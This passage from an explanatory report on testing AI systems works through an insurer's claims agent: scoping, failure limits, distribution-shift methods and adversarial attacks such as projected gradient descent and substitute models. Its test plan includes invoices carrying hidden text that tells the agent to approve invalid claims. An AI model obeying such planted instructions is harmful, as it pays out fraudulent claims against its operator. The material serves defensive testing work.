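Testers then need to know how much of the system they may see. In black-box testing they get no information about the system's design and internal details, in white-box testing they get all of it, and in grey-box testing they get some. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, black-box testing comes closest to an outside attacker's view, while white-box testing can check more of the defences. A system often needs a mixture. For example, if the insurer rents its model from a supplier, the testers can examine the model only from outside, but the insurer can show them its own instructions, filters and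 logs.

It is reasonable to give testers more knowledge than the attacker in the threat model has, because testers have only weeks to work out what the agent's instructions contain, while real fraudsters may have years. But the test report must state what access the testers had, or readers may mistake an attack that needed inside knowledge for one that any customer could carry out.

The insurer and the testers put all this into rules of engagement, much as they would for a penetration test. Sinha and colleagues say the organisation should define the scope, the threats that matter most and the evidence it wants, and should protect testers who act in good faith from legal action. The testers should stay within the agreed bounds and report what they find through the agreed channels. If a supplier limits the number of queries, the test plan must also stay within that limit.

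### Which version to test, and why to start with ordinary claims

OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system that customers use. They should also send attacks through the system's normal entrance, so that its filters can stop them. A test that bypasses an email filter may exaggerate the danger, while one that uses a dummy payment service will miss a danger if the dummy refuses a £501 payment that the real service would make.

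Testers can work on the live system or on a separate copy. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that testing on the live system can slow the service and set off its alarms, and that a system that learns from its users may also learn from the hostile inputs. Results from a copy may differ from those in production. For an agent that moves money, a copy is the only reasonable choice, and the testers should list every known difference between it and the live system.

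They also need to freeze the copy. If a developer improves the instructions halfway through, the results come from two different agents. Freezing is harder with a rented model, because the supplier may release a new version during the test. The insurer can ask for a fixed version. If the supplier refuses, the testers can repeat some of the first day's claims on the last day to see whether the results have changed.

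Before applying any stress, the testers run ordinary claims to check whether the safeguards work at all and to get a baseline error rate. The agent gets 0.5% of ordinary claims wrong, so an 8% error rate on storm claims suggests that the storm conditions are causing the additional errors. If both rates were 8%, the developers would need to look for another cause.

Ordinary claims also expose safeguards that are too strict. An agent that refuses every claim with an attachment will score perfectly on a test of whether it obeys instructions hidden in attachments. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing harmless inputs as well as attacks, to check that the defences don't block too many of the harmless ones.

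### What counts as a failure, and how many are acceptable

A failure criterion defines what counts as a failure, and an acceptance limit sets how many failures the risk owner, the person accountable for the risk, will tolerate. The risk owner, here the head of claims, should agree both with the testers before the first run, because afterwards almost everyone has a reason to read the results generously. Developers who want to launch, for example, may treat a 4% failure rate as close enough to a 3% limit. The testers can measure the failure rate, but they have no authority to accept the losses that would result.

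OWASP AI Exchange counts a prompt injection test as failed if the harm is too severe given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know which inputs work, so an attack is likely wherever attackers can write to the system directly. An attack that succeeds but quickly triggers an alert may be tolerable if staff can respond in time. Testers shouldn't dismiss a severe outcome just because they rarely saw it.

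The number itself has to come from the organisation. In Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the testing firm advises organisations to set thresholds according to their own risk tolerance. For losses in money, the head of claims can work backwards from the insurer's risk appetite, the amount of a risk that it has decided to bear:

acceptable failure rate = acceptable loss ÷ (number of cases × average loss per failure)

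Suppose the insurer will accept losses of £90,000 a year from mistakes on storm claims. If it handles 10,000 of these claims a year and loses an average of £300 per mistake, the highest error rate it can accept is 90,000 ÷ (10,000 × 300), or 3%.

Nobody knows how many fraudsters will try hidden instructions, so the head of claims sets the limit on false payments for a single campaign of 1,000 attempts. If the insurer will accept losses of £2,500 per campaign and each false payment costs up to £500, the limit is five payments, or 0.5% of attempts. This limit has to apply to the most successful wording, not the average. Suppose testers try 100 wordings equally often, and 99 never work but one works half the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, which is within the limit, but a fraudster who uses the successful wording 1,000 times would collect about 500 payments, worth up to £250,000.

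A limit also needs a decision rule that connects results to actions, such as blocking a release or requiring further review. Zhou recommends such rules because even well-designed tests may otherwise change nothing. The head of claims may revise a limit later, for instance if repair costs rise, but should record the reason and the date.

### How much testing each risk deserves

Zhou's framework, published in January 2026 for language-model features in regulated software, bases the depth of testing on the consequences of failure. A feature that influences clinical work or accesses sensitive data gets extensive tests of its accuracy, policy compliance and handling of private information. A convenience feature that rephrases documentation may start with a light set of tests and some monitoring. The framework applies the same principle to changes. A new model supplier may require the full set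 of tests plus red teaming, while a small edit to the instructions may require only part of the set.

The framework also assigns each test to the layer most responsible for the risk. The layers are the guardrails that screen inputs and outputs, the software that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application with its users. If the claims agent cites an outdated policy, for example, the testers would look first at how it retrieves documents.

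There is little evidence that the framework works. Zhou drew it from published research, regulators' guidance and experience with an assistant for a clinical research platform. Zhou says the paper includes a case study of that assistant, but it gives only examples of how the assistant could fail, with no test results. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations, and that it prescribes no metrics or thresholds. Two insurers could therefore follow it and test to very different depths. Ranking tests by consequence is still sensible, but nobody has shown that it prevents more harm than spending the same money another way.

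On any budget, testers must choose between trying many things briefly and measuring a few things well. A few runs in each area can reveal a failure that happens often, but cannot establish a rate as low as 0.5%. With 40 tester-days, the insurer might use 10 for a shallow pass over all six of Zhou's categories, 24 for the two scenarios that could cost the most, and 6 to follow up on what the shallow pass finds. Without the shallow pass, the testers would measure only the risks that someone had already thought of.

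The wording of testers' instructions affects what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had an AI model carry out 22,500 simulated attacks on five target models, including itself. They varied only the attacker's instructions. Some named a broad harm, such as physical harm, and others a specific one, such as providing steps for making the poison ricin. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of attempts with the broad instructions about physical harm and 5.3% with the most specific ones, apparently because naming the poison triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions did best across the five models, with a success rate of 22.7% compared with 20.7% for the broad ones.

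Neither breadth nor depth is always better, which is a reason to include some of each. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Human testers may respond to their instructions differently. But Feffer and colleagues' broader conclusion, that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions never covered, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

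OWASP AI Exchange tells testers of agents to set minimum coverage criteria at the start, stating which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many inputs. At the end, they should report every category they did not test as a finding, because readers could otherwise mistake a gap in the report for a clean result.

### A scope for the claims agent

The insurer's scope could fit on one page. Customers often attach documents such as plumbers' invoices to their emails, so the second scenario uses these attachments.

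| Decision | What the insurer and testers agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to launch the agent |
| Risk owner | The head of claims |
| System | The model, its instructions, filters, policy documents and payment tool, with a dummy payment service that has the same limits as the real one |
| Users | Policyholders, brokers and executors who write in English |
| Version | The one due for launch, frozen; after any change, the testers repeat the affected scenario |
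| Tester access | Full view of the insurer's instructions, filters and logs; the supplier's model from outside only |
| Check before stress | Ordinary claims, with no more than 1% decided wrongly |
| Report the same day | Any payment above £500, or any disclosure of another customer's data |
| Not tested | Other languages, retouched photos, tampering with training data, and the website, which the penetration tester covers |

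| | Storm claims | Instructions hidden in customers' documents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Claims modelled on the insurer's three worst recent storms | Invoices with hidden text telling the agent to approve an invalid claim |
| Attacker | None | A policyholder or tradesperson without inside knowledge, making up to 1,000 attempts |
| One failure | The agent pays or refuses against the agreed view of two senior handlers, or gets the sum wrong by more than £50 | The agent pays a claim that it reliably refuses when the hidden text is absent |
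| Limit | 3% of claims | 0.5% of attempts with the most successful wording, and no payment above £500 |
| If the agent exceeds the limit | Staff handle storm claims until it passes a new test | Staff approve every claim with an attachment until it passes a new test |

At the rates assumed earlier, 8% for storm claims and 2% for hidden instructions, the agent would exceed both limits. The head of claims could still launch it for ordinary claims without attachments, because the last row already shows who would handle the rest.

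## How is a system tested on conditions it was not built for?

The insurer's scope requires claims modelled on its three worst recent storms. But senior handlers have agreed the right answers for only some of those claims, and the next storm will differ from all three. To compensate, the testers can deliberately degrade ordinary claims, give extra weight to the storm claims they have, or alter a whole dataset by a formula. The right method depends on what the storm changes.

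### What can shift

In a shift of inputs, the mix of insurance claims changes but the correct decision on any given claim does not. After a storm, flooded kitchens might make up half the claims instead of a twentieth, but the policy covers them exactly as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If x is a claim and y is the correct decision on it, P(x) changes while P(y | x), the chance of each decision given the claim, stays the same. Testers can therefore reuse the correct decisions already recorded for old claims.

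The frequency of outcomes can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose the insurer also runs a predictive model that flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, then among 1,000 claims the model flags 16 of the 20 fraudulent claims and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so about one flag in four is correct. If fraud falls to 0.5%, the model flags 4 fraudulent claims and about 50 honest ones, so only about one flag in thirteen is correct. The model recognises each kind of claim as well as before, but investigators spend more of their time on honest claims. In a recession, fraud may rise, and a larger share of flags would then be correct.

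In concept drift, the correct decision for the same claim changes. The insurer might rewrite its policy to exclude slow leaks, so that handlers should refuse a claim in April that they would have been right to pay £300 for in March, given the same email and photo. Monitoring the incoming claims would not reveal the problem, because they look the same. Senior handlers have to decide the test claims again, because the old answers are now wrong.

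Researchers have studied some shifts much more than others. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on choosing test inputs for neural networks. Eleven used adversarial inputs and eight used corrupted ones, but only two used natural shifts and none used label shift.

### How models with equal scores came apart

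D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail differently in new conditions. Before 2020, researchers usually blamed such failures on a flaw in the training data, such as the surgeons' ink marks in the skin-lesion photos, but a flaw shared by both models should make them fail in the same way.

A simple model of an epidemic has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. An illness with β = 1.1 and D = 1 grows at a rate of 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both fit the early data perfectly, but the model predicts that about 0.4% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first and about 30% at the peak of the second. The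 forecast depends on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting procedure starts.

The team then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 50 times, each time with a different random seed. They tested the resulting models on ordinary photos, on photos artificially damaged at the benchmark's highest intensity level, and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

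| Test photos | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photos | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Accuracy on pixelated photos had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about ten points apart, compared with about half a point on ordinary photos. The small differences in held-out score barely predicted which models would be most accurate on damaged photos. A larger classifier, trained first on 300 million images, was much more accurate on damaged photos, but its accuracy under changed contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photos.

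Ten models that look for eye disease in photos of the retina varied more in performance on photos from a type of camera missing from their training data than on ordinary test photos. One hundred language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another all had accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary test data, but their scores varied much more on most stress tests.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. If the insurer retrains its agent, even on the same claims with the same code, last month's storm result does not apply to the new model. Because retrained versions can vary, the insurer could train several and keep the one that does best under stress. It should then test that version on fresh storm claims, in case it did well by chance.

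Models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions on up to about half the cases in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most on borderline cases, and disproportionately for people from minority groups. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter language model, identical except for the random seed, differed by 7.7 percentage points in accuracy. No change to the data or training recipe in the study had as large an effect.

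Other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty language models trained from scratch and found mostly consistent accuracy across seeds, with two outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models become more alike again late in training while smaller ones never do, so scale may reduce the problem. But both studies mainly compared models on ordinary text and standard tasks, and D'Amour's models also agreed on ordinary data.

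### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of test. One is the stratified test, which divides existing test data into groups and compares the results. The insurer could compare storm claims with ordinary ones, or brokers with policyholders. This needs no new data, but it covers only groups already in the data, and small groups give noisy results. The team compared ten skin-condition classifiers across skin types and found that chance could explain much of the extra variation within groups.

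A shifted test measures a system's average performance on a new dataset that differs from the training data in a chosen way. The testers might compress every photo, or collect claims from a region where the insurer has never sold policies.

A contrastive test compares matched versions of the same case. The testers send a claim twice with only the customer's name changed, and the agent should offer the same sum. Then they replace the photo of a soaked ceiling with one of a dry ceiling, and the agent should offer nothing. Such tests can find faults that don't show up in an average. If changing the name raises half the offers by £30 and lowers the other half by £30, the average offer stays the same even though every individual offer changed. Testers can also use these tests without an agreed right answer, since they only need to know whether the answer should change.

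### Damaging the inputs by degrees

Graded corruption is the simplest kind of shifted test. The testers take claims with known answers and apply one kind of corruption, such as photo compression, at several levels. They run the agent at each level and plot its error rate against the original answers. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of claims wrong with clear photos, 1% at compression level 3 and 6% at level 4. The insurer can then tell its app developers how much compression the agent can handle, and send claims with more heavily compressed photos to staff.

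The original answer remains valid only while the photo still shows the evidence for it. If compression has erased the crack, a handler couldn't approve the claim from that photo either, and the correct response may be to ask for a better one. So people should judge a sample of the altered photos at each level. The same level can also affect accuracy very differently depending on the type of change. In D'Amour's tests, the models were 60.7% accurate at the highest level of changed brightness and 9.1% accurate at the highest level of changed contrast, though the benchmark gives both levels the same number.

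Language models can also be tested under graded stress. *REST* (2025) raised the difficulty over five levels by giving models several problems at once. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored about 95% on easy school maths at every level, but fell from 72.9% to 41.9% on AIME 2024, a harder competition. A tester who used only easy problems would have concluded that the extra load made no difference. A similar test for the claims agent would put three leaks and a broken window into one email, and would include some difficult claims.

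### Reweighting old claims to imitate a storm

If the files contain some storm claims, the testers can estimate the error rate in a storm without making any new ones. They count each old claim more or less heavily, until the mix matches the scenario. Leest and colleagues give the weight for a claim of type A as

weight = P_E(A) ÷ P_R(A)

where P_R(A) is that type's share of the reference data, which have known answers, and P_E(A) is its share in the conditions under test.

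Suppose the insurer has 20,000 claims with agreed answers, of which 1,000 followed storms. The agent gets 80 of the storm claims wrong (8%) and 95 of the 19,000 ordinary ones (0.5%). The scenario is a week of floods in which 60% of claims are storm claims.

- Each storm claim gets a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12.
- Each ordinary claim gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.42.
- The weighted number of mistakes is 80 × 12 + 95 × 0.42 ≈ 1,000.
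- The estimated error rate is 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5%.

The unweighted error rate on the same claims is under 0.9%. When claims have many features, the testers can't count types by hand, but they can train a simple classifier to tell reference claims from scenario claims and turn its estimated odds into weights.

The method works only if the files contain every type of claim that occurs in the scenario, because missing claims can't be reweighted. The claims within each type, and their right answers, must also be the same as before. If past storms brought rain through roofs and the next one brings seawater through doors, the 8% may be wrong, and reweighting will multiply the mistake by twelve.

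Large weights also make the estimate less stable, because it depends mostly on 1,000 claims. The 20,000 weighted claims carry about as much information as 2,700 equally weighted ones, as estimated by the standard formula (Σw)² ÷ Σw². Leest and colleagues cap weights at 5. That cap would lower the estimated error rate in this example to 3.4%, making the estimate more stable but too low. Collecting more storm claims is better than adjusting the cap.

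### Moving the data a limited distance

Reweighting only rearranges claims that the insurer already has. Other methods change the claims themselves and use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far they have moved. This is the lowest cost of turning one dataset into another, when moving a record further costs more. If claims for £100, £200 and £300 become claims for £150, £250 and £350, the cheapest way is to move each by £50, and the distance is £50. The version that squares each move is

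W₂²(P, Q) = min ∫ ‖x − y‖² dπ(x, y)

where the minimum is over every plan π for pairing the records in P with the records in Q.

In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) choose a feature, such as age, and a new average for it. They then find the dataset closest to the original that has this new average. In the simplest case, they add the same amount to that feature in every record. For example, testers could raise the average claim by £50 by adding £100 to half the claims or £50 to all of them. The average squared change is 5,000 in the first case and 2,500 in the second, so the second dataset is closer to the original.

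The paper's experiments shift a feature's average in 21 steps, from the feature's 5th percentile to its 95th, and count how many predictions change. This is simpler than the method described in its introduction, which searches for the most damaging shift within a set distance. Models used census records for 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Shifting the average age or level of education changed nearly 10% of the predictions. Brightening photos of clothes changed almost 20% of the labels from a classifier that had been 91% accurate, while darkening them had little effect. In brighter photos, the classifier recognised fewer sandals and sneakers and labelled more items as ankle boots.

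These figures do not measure errors, because the altered records have no true answers and some predictions ought to change. Better-educated people tend to earn more, for example. The shifts can also be very unrealistic. Adding 20 years to everyone's age makes a student middle-aged without changing her job or marital status. Moving the average age to the 95th percentile makes the typical person older than 95% of people used to be. Similarly, the claims agent will certainly receive some claims for £480, but no storm will raise the average claim to that amount.

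A true worst-case search looks for the dataset Q that maximises the model's average loss while staying within a distance ρ of the original P:

maximise E_Q[ℓ(y, f(x))], subject to W(P, Q) ≤ ρ

*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) explains how to build a dataset for this kind of test. An algorithm changes each record to raise the model's loss, with a penalty for larger changes, so that it finds cases that are harmful but still plausible. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses the same idea to audit fairness, by calculating an upper limit on how unequally a model could treat two groups under any shift in the data within a chosen distance.

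Choosing ρ is difficult, and the choice largely determines the worst-case estimate. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that for a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of μ, the highest rate within distance ρ is μ + ρ, up to a maximum of 1, if changing one outcome counts as a move of one unit. For example, an error rate of 0.5% with ρ = 0.03 has a worst case of 3.5%. The insurer could reasonably start by measuring the distance between a calm month and each of its three worst storms, then setting ρ a little above the largest distance.

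### Testing shifts that are already happening

Once the agent is live, testers can use the shifts that actually occur instead of imagined ones. Because the correct answers for new cases arrive late, Leest and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to reproduce each observed shift in older data with known answers. To do that, testers must know whether the customers have changed or a fault has corrupted the data, because the two can look identical.

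The researchers' main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, or because a failed link between two databases has replaced their activity with zeros. The researchers tried reweighting in both cases and measured its error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of actual leavers the model finds. When people did listen less, the estimate was off by 0.01. When a simulated fault erased the activity of half the subscribers, it was off by 0.16, worse than assuming that nothing had changed (0.09). Reweighting had treated loyal subscribers with missing records as people who were about to leave.

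The proposed method handles the two causes separately. It recreates each known fault in the older data, for example by deleting the same share of records. Then it reweights those data to match today's customers, using only features the faults did not affect. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

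The method also estimates which repair would help most. The researchers followed the streaming model for twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a broken link to customer profiles affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little. Fixing a fault in the payment categories, which sounds less serious, would have helped most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

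These were real datasets with artificial faults, and in the main experiments the researchers gave the method information on which faults were present. Even so, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The insurer could use this approach when a storm and a faulty app update coincide, but only if its engineers log how the app processes each photo.

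*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods that estimate accuracy without new answers also fail when the shift involves groups with strong misleading correlations, such as photos where a tape measure happens to accompany honest claims. It is safer to have handlers decide a sample of the new claims. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing such a sample and recommend picking inputs that differ as much as possible from one another, which gave more accurate estimates than methods designed for that purpose. Choosing the claims that the agent is least sure about would find more mistakes but make the overall error rate look too high.

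### What happened when researchers took away the X-ray

*The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study of medical benchmarks, used contrastive tests to find out how leading models of 2025 reached their scores. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On a benchmark from the medical journal JAMA, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

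The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, though random guessing would give only 20%. To find out why GPT-5 beat chance without the image, the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Its score without the image fell to 20%, so it had apparently been using familiar combinations of questions and options. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, because the wrong answers were easier to rule out.

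In another test, the team took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so this result is less clear-cut than the others.

The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, because it usually refused to answer. Refusals count as failures on the benchmark, though a hospital would prefer them. The prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an option, which discouraged the models from pointing out that the image was missing. So the study is better evidence about what the benchmarks measure than about how a model would behave in a clinic. Newer models did better than older ones even in the stress tests, and today's models may do better still.

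*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026) tested four leading models in conditions closer to real consultations. Emotional wording lowered one of GPT-5's scores by 39%, the largest fall among the four. When the researchers added contradictions, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases. Yet all four models did equally well at recognising which problems were urgent. For the insurer, the equivalent is a distressed customer whose email gives conflicting accounts of when the leak began.

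### Telling a plausible shift from an arbitrary one

All of these methods can produce conditions that will never occur. The best safeguard is to name an event that would cause the shift. An app update could compress every photo, but no event could make every claimant 20 years older overnight. A real event also changes several things at once. A storm brings larger claims, worse photos, more first-time claimants and more hurried emails, so a test that changes only the size of the claim misses the other changes. Basing the test on three real storms keeps these changes together.

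Testers can also use records to decide how large a shift to test, although a test limited to past events would have missed the bond yields of 1994. The insurer might start with its worst storm, double the number of claims, and ask an experienced claims handler whether the result is believable.

Testing a system on artificially damaged data can't replace testing it on natural shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of ten real-world datasets, where even methods that excelled on synthetic tests still had large drops in performance. An agent that handles digitally blurred photos may still fail on photos that customers took by torchlight.

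Arbitrary tests can still be useful. No hospital would ask a model to diagnose an X-ray without providing the image, but doing so in a test exposed a shortcut that could matter elsewhere. The insurer can learn from such a failure, but it shouldn't multiply the failure rate by the number of claims it expects, because it has no estimate of how many claims will involve the test's conditions.

The choice of shift can also make a model look better than it is. Monteiro and Loubes found that raising the average capital gain in the census data made a model's predictions look fairer between women and men, although the model was unchanged. A supplier could similarly make a storm look harmless by filling it with simple claims. The head of claims should therefore settle the details of the storm at the same time as the failure limits.

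## How is a system tested against deliberate attack?

A fraudster keeps trying until something works, so testers have to search for the worst input an attacker could realistically produce. They can learn about accidental errors, such as those caused by storms and app updates, from typical cases, but an agent that handles typical claims well may still be fooled every time by one particular photo or sentence. Testers can use calculus to guide the search for many predictive models, but they usually have to rely on trial and error for a rented language model.

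### The worst change within a limit

Suppose the insurer also uses a classifier that tells fresh water damage from old stains in photos. A fraudster wants to alter a photo of an old stain so that the classifier calls it fresh, but a claims handler sees nothing odd. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a search for the change that raises the model's loss the most:

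worst-case risk = E[ max ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) ], where the maximum is over every change δ in a set S

Here x is the photo, y is the right answer, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A common choice of S lets each pixel change by at most ε. When ε is zero, this is an ordinary held-out test.

Nobody can try every possible change to a photo with thousands of pixels, so testers use projected gradient descent. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction, then repeats:

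xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(y, f(xₜ))) )

If a pixel has changed by more than the limit ε, the projection Π reduces the change to ε. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose the step size α is 0.01 and ε is 0.03. After four steps in the same direction, a pixel would have changed by 0.04, so the projection reduces the change to 0.03. Although the attack's name includes the word "descent", it moves towards a higher loss.

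A gradient-based attack can stop at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they accept that isolated worse cases could exist.

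In 2017, researchers trained networks on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of the images in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photos. Accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker knew, rising to more than 95% and 64% when the attacker could not see inside the network.

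Accuracy under attack also depends on ε, the limit on the size of the change, so testers run the attack at several limits and plot the results. The insurer's classifier might get 97% of untouched photos right, 88% at ε = 0.01, 52% at 0.02 and 6% at 0.03. Testers can also use the curve to check the attack itself. True worst-case accuracy can't rise as the limit grows, because a larger limit still allows all the smaller changes. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every photo plain grey, so if the classifier still seems accurate there, the attack is broken.

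### A guarantee from random noise

When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The paper presents a method for proving that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the system's answer.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a photo, adds different random noise to each, and gives the classifier's most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives its most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change smaller than

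R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A change of that size could alter 1,000 pixels by about 5 brightness levels each, out of 255. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, R would be 1.16.

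The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original photo and one around a slightly altered version. Because most of the new cloud lies where the old one did, the frequency of each answer can change only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues identify the most vulnerable classifier that would give the observed frequencies, and R is the distance at which that classifier would reach a tie.

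They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, choosing the best noise level for each size of change:

| Size of change | Photos with a guaranteed correct answer | Accuracy on untouched photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise can protect against larger changes, but it also hides details the classifier needs, so accuracy on untouched photos falls. A given classifier's worst-case accuracy is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its guaranteed accuracy. If an attack left the smoothed classifier right on 60% of photos and the guarantee covered 49%, its worst-case accuracy would be between 49% and 60%.

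The guarantee requires the classifier to process many copies of each photo, and it has a small chance of being wrong because testers can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples. It applies only to the smoothed classifier and to small pixel changes, so it doesn't stop a fraudster from sending a genuine photo of somebody else's ceiling. A limit on pixel changes also doesn't carry over easily to emails, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

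### What a real attacker could change

A limit such as ε only roughly approximates the changes a fraudster could make undetected. OWASP AI Exchange therefore has testers first decide which altered inputs are feasible, by considering whether the attacker could produce them and whether they would get past automatic checks and human reviewers. If the insurer's app takes and compresses the photo itself, a fraudster has little control over individual pixels.

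The search depends on the attacker's access. Someone with the model's weights can calculate gradients, while someone without them can alter a photo repeatedly and watch only how the model's answers change. Testers should check whether the system would detect or slow down such a search, since a fraudster who needs 5,000 answers from the insurer's classifier may have to submit 5,000 claims.

An attacker who can't see inside a model can build a substitute and use it to develop attacks on the original. OWASP AI Exchange gives the hypothetical example of a system that estimates a horse's age from a photo. The testers can't see inside the system, and searching through its answers turns up nothing harmful. They then train their own model on a database of horse photos with known ages and alter photos to fool it. Some of the altered photos also fool the original system, and one would cause unacceptable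 harm, so the system fails the test. Keeping a model secret may not protect it if an attacker can find data for the same task.

### Attacks in stressed markets

Attacks and difficult conditions can coincide, but testers usually study them separately. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) studied them together, using loans made through Lending Club in 2014 and 2015. The study used the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, to separate calm periods from stressed ones. It trained one model to predict defaults in each and ran the same projected-gradient attack on 2,000 test loans per period.

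The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen loan that defaulted as riskier than one that did not. Both models scored 1.0000 before the attack. Afterwards, the calm-period model scored 0.9554, a drop of 0.0446, and the stressed-period model scored 0.9123, a drop of 0.0877. By this measure, the attack did 1.97 times as much damage in stressed markets.

Other measures in the same study do not show a doubling:

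| Effect of the attack | Calm markets | Stressed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in predicted loss per loan | $334 | $320 |
| Rise in missed defaults when the model flags half the loans, in points | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Rise in missed defaults when the model flags the riskiest tenth, in points | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The cause is also in doubt. A perfect score before the attack is implausible for real lending, and suggests that the data revealed which loans had defaulted. The calm-period model was trained on far more loans, so the two models differed in more than the state of the market. D'Amour and colleagues found that even models trained on identical data can behave differently under stress. The attack was also crude. Baviskar estimated gradients by changing each feature by 0.0001, but both models consist of decision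 trees, whose scores change in jumps, so a change that small would usually leave the score the same.

The study is a good reason to test attacks under stress, but a lender can't use it to estimate how much worse the attacks would be. The insurer can run its own version cheaply by adding the same hidden instructions to storm claims and ordinary claims and comparing the results.

### Testing an agent for prompt injection

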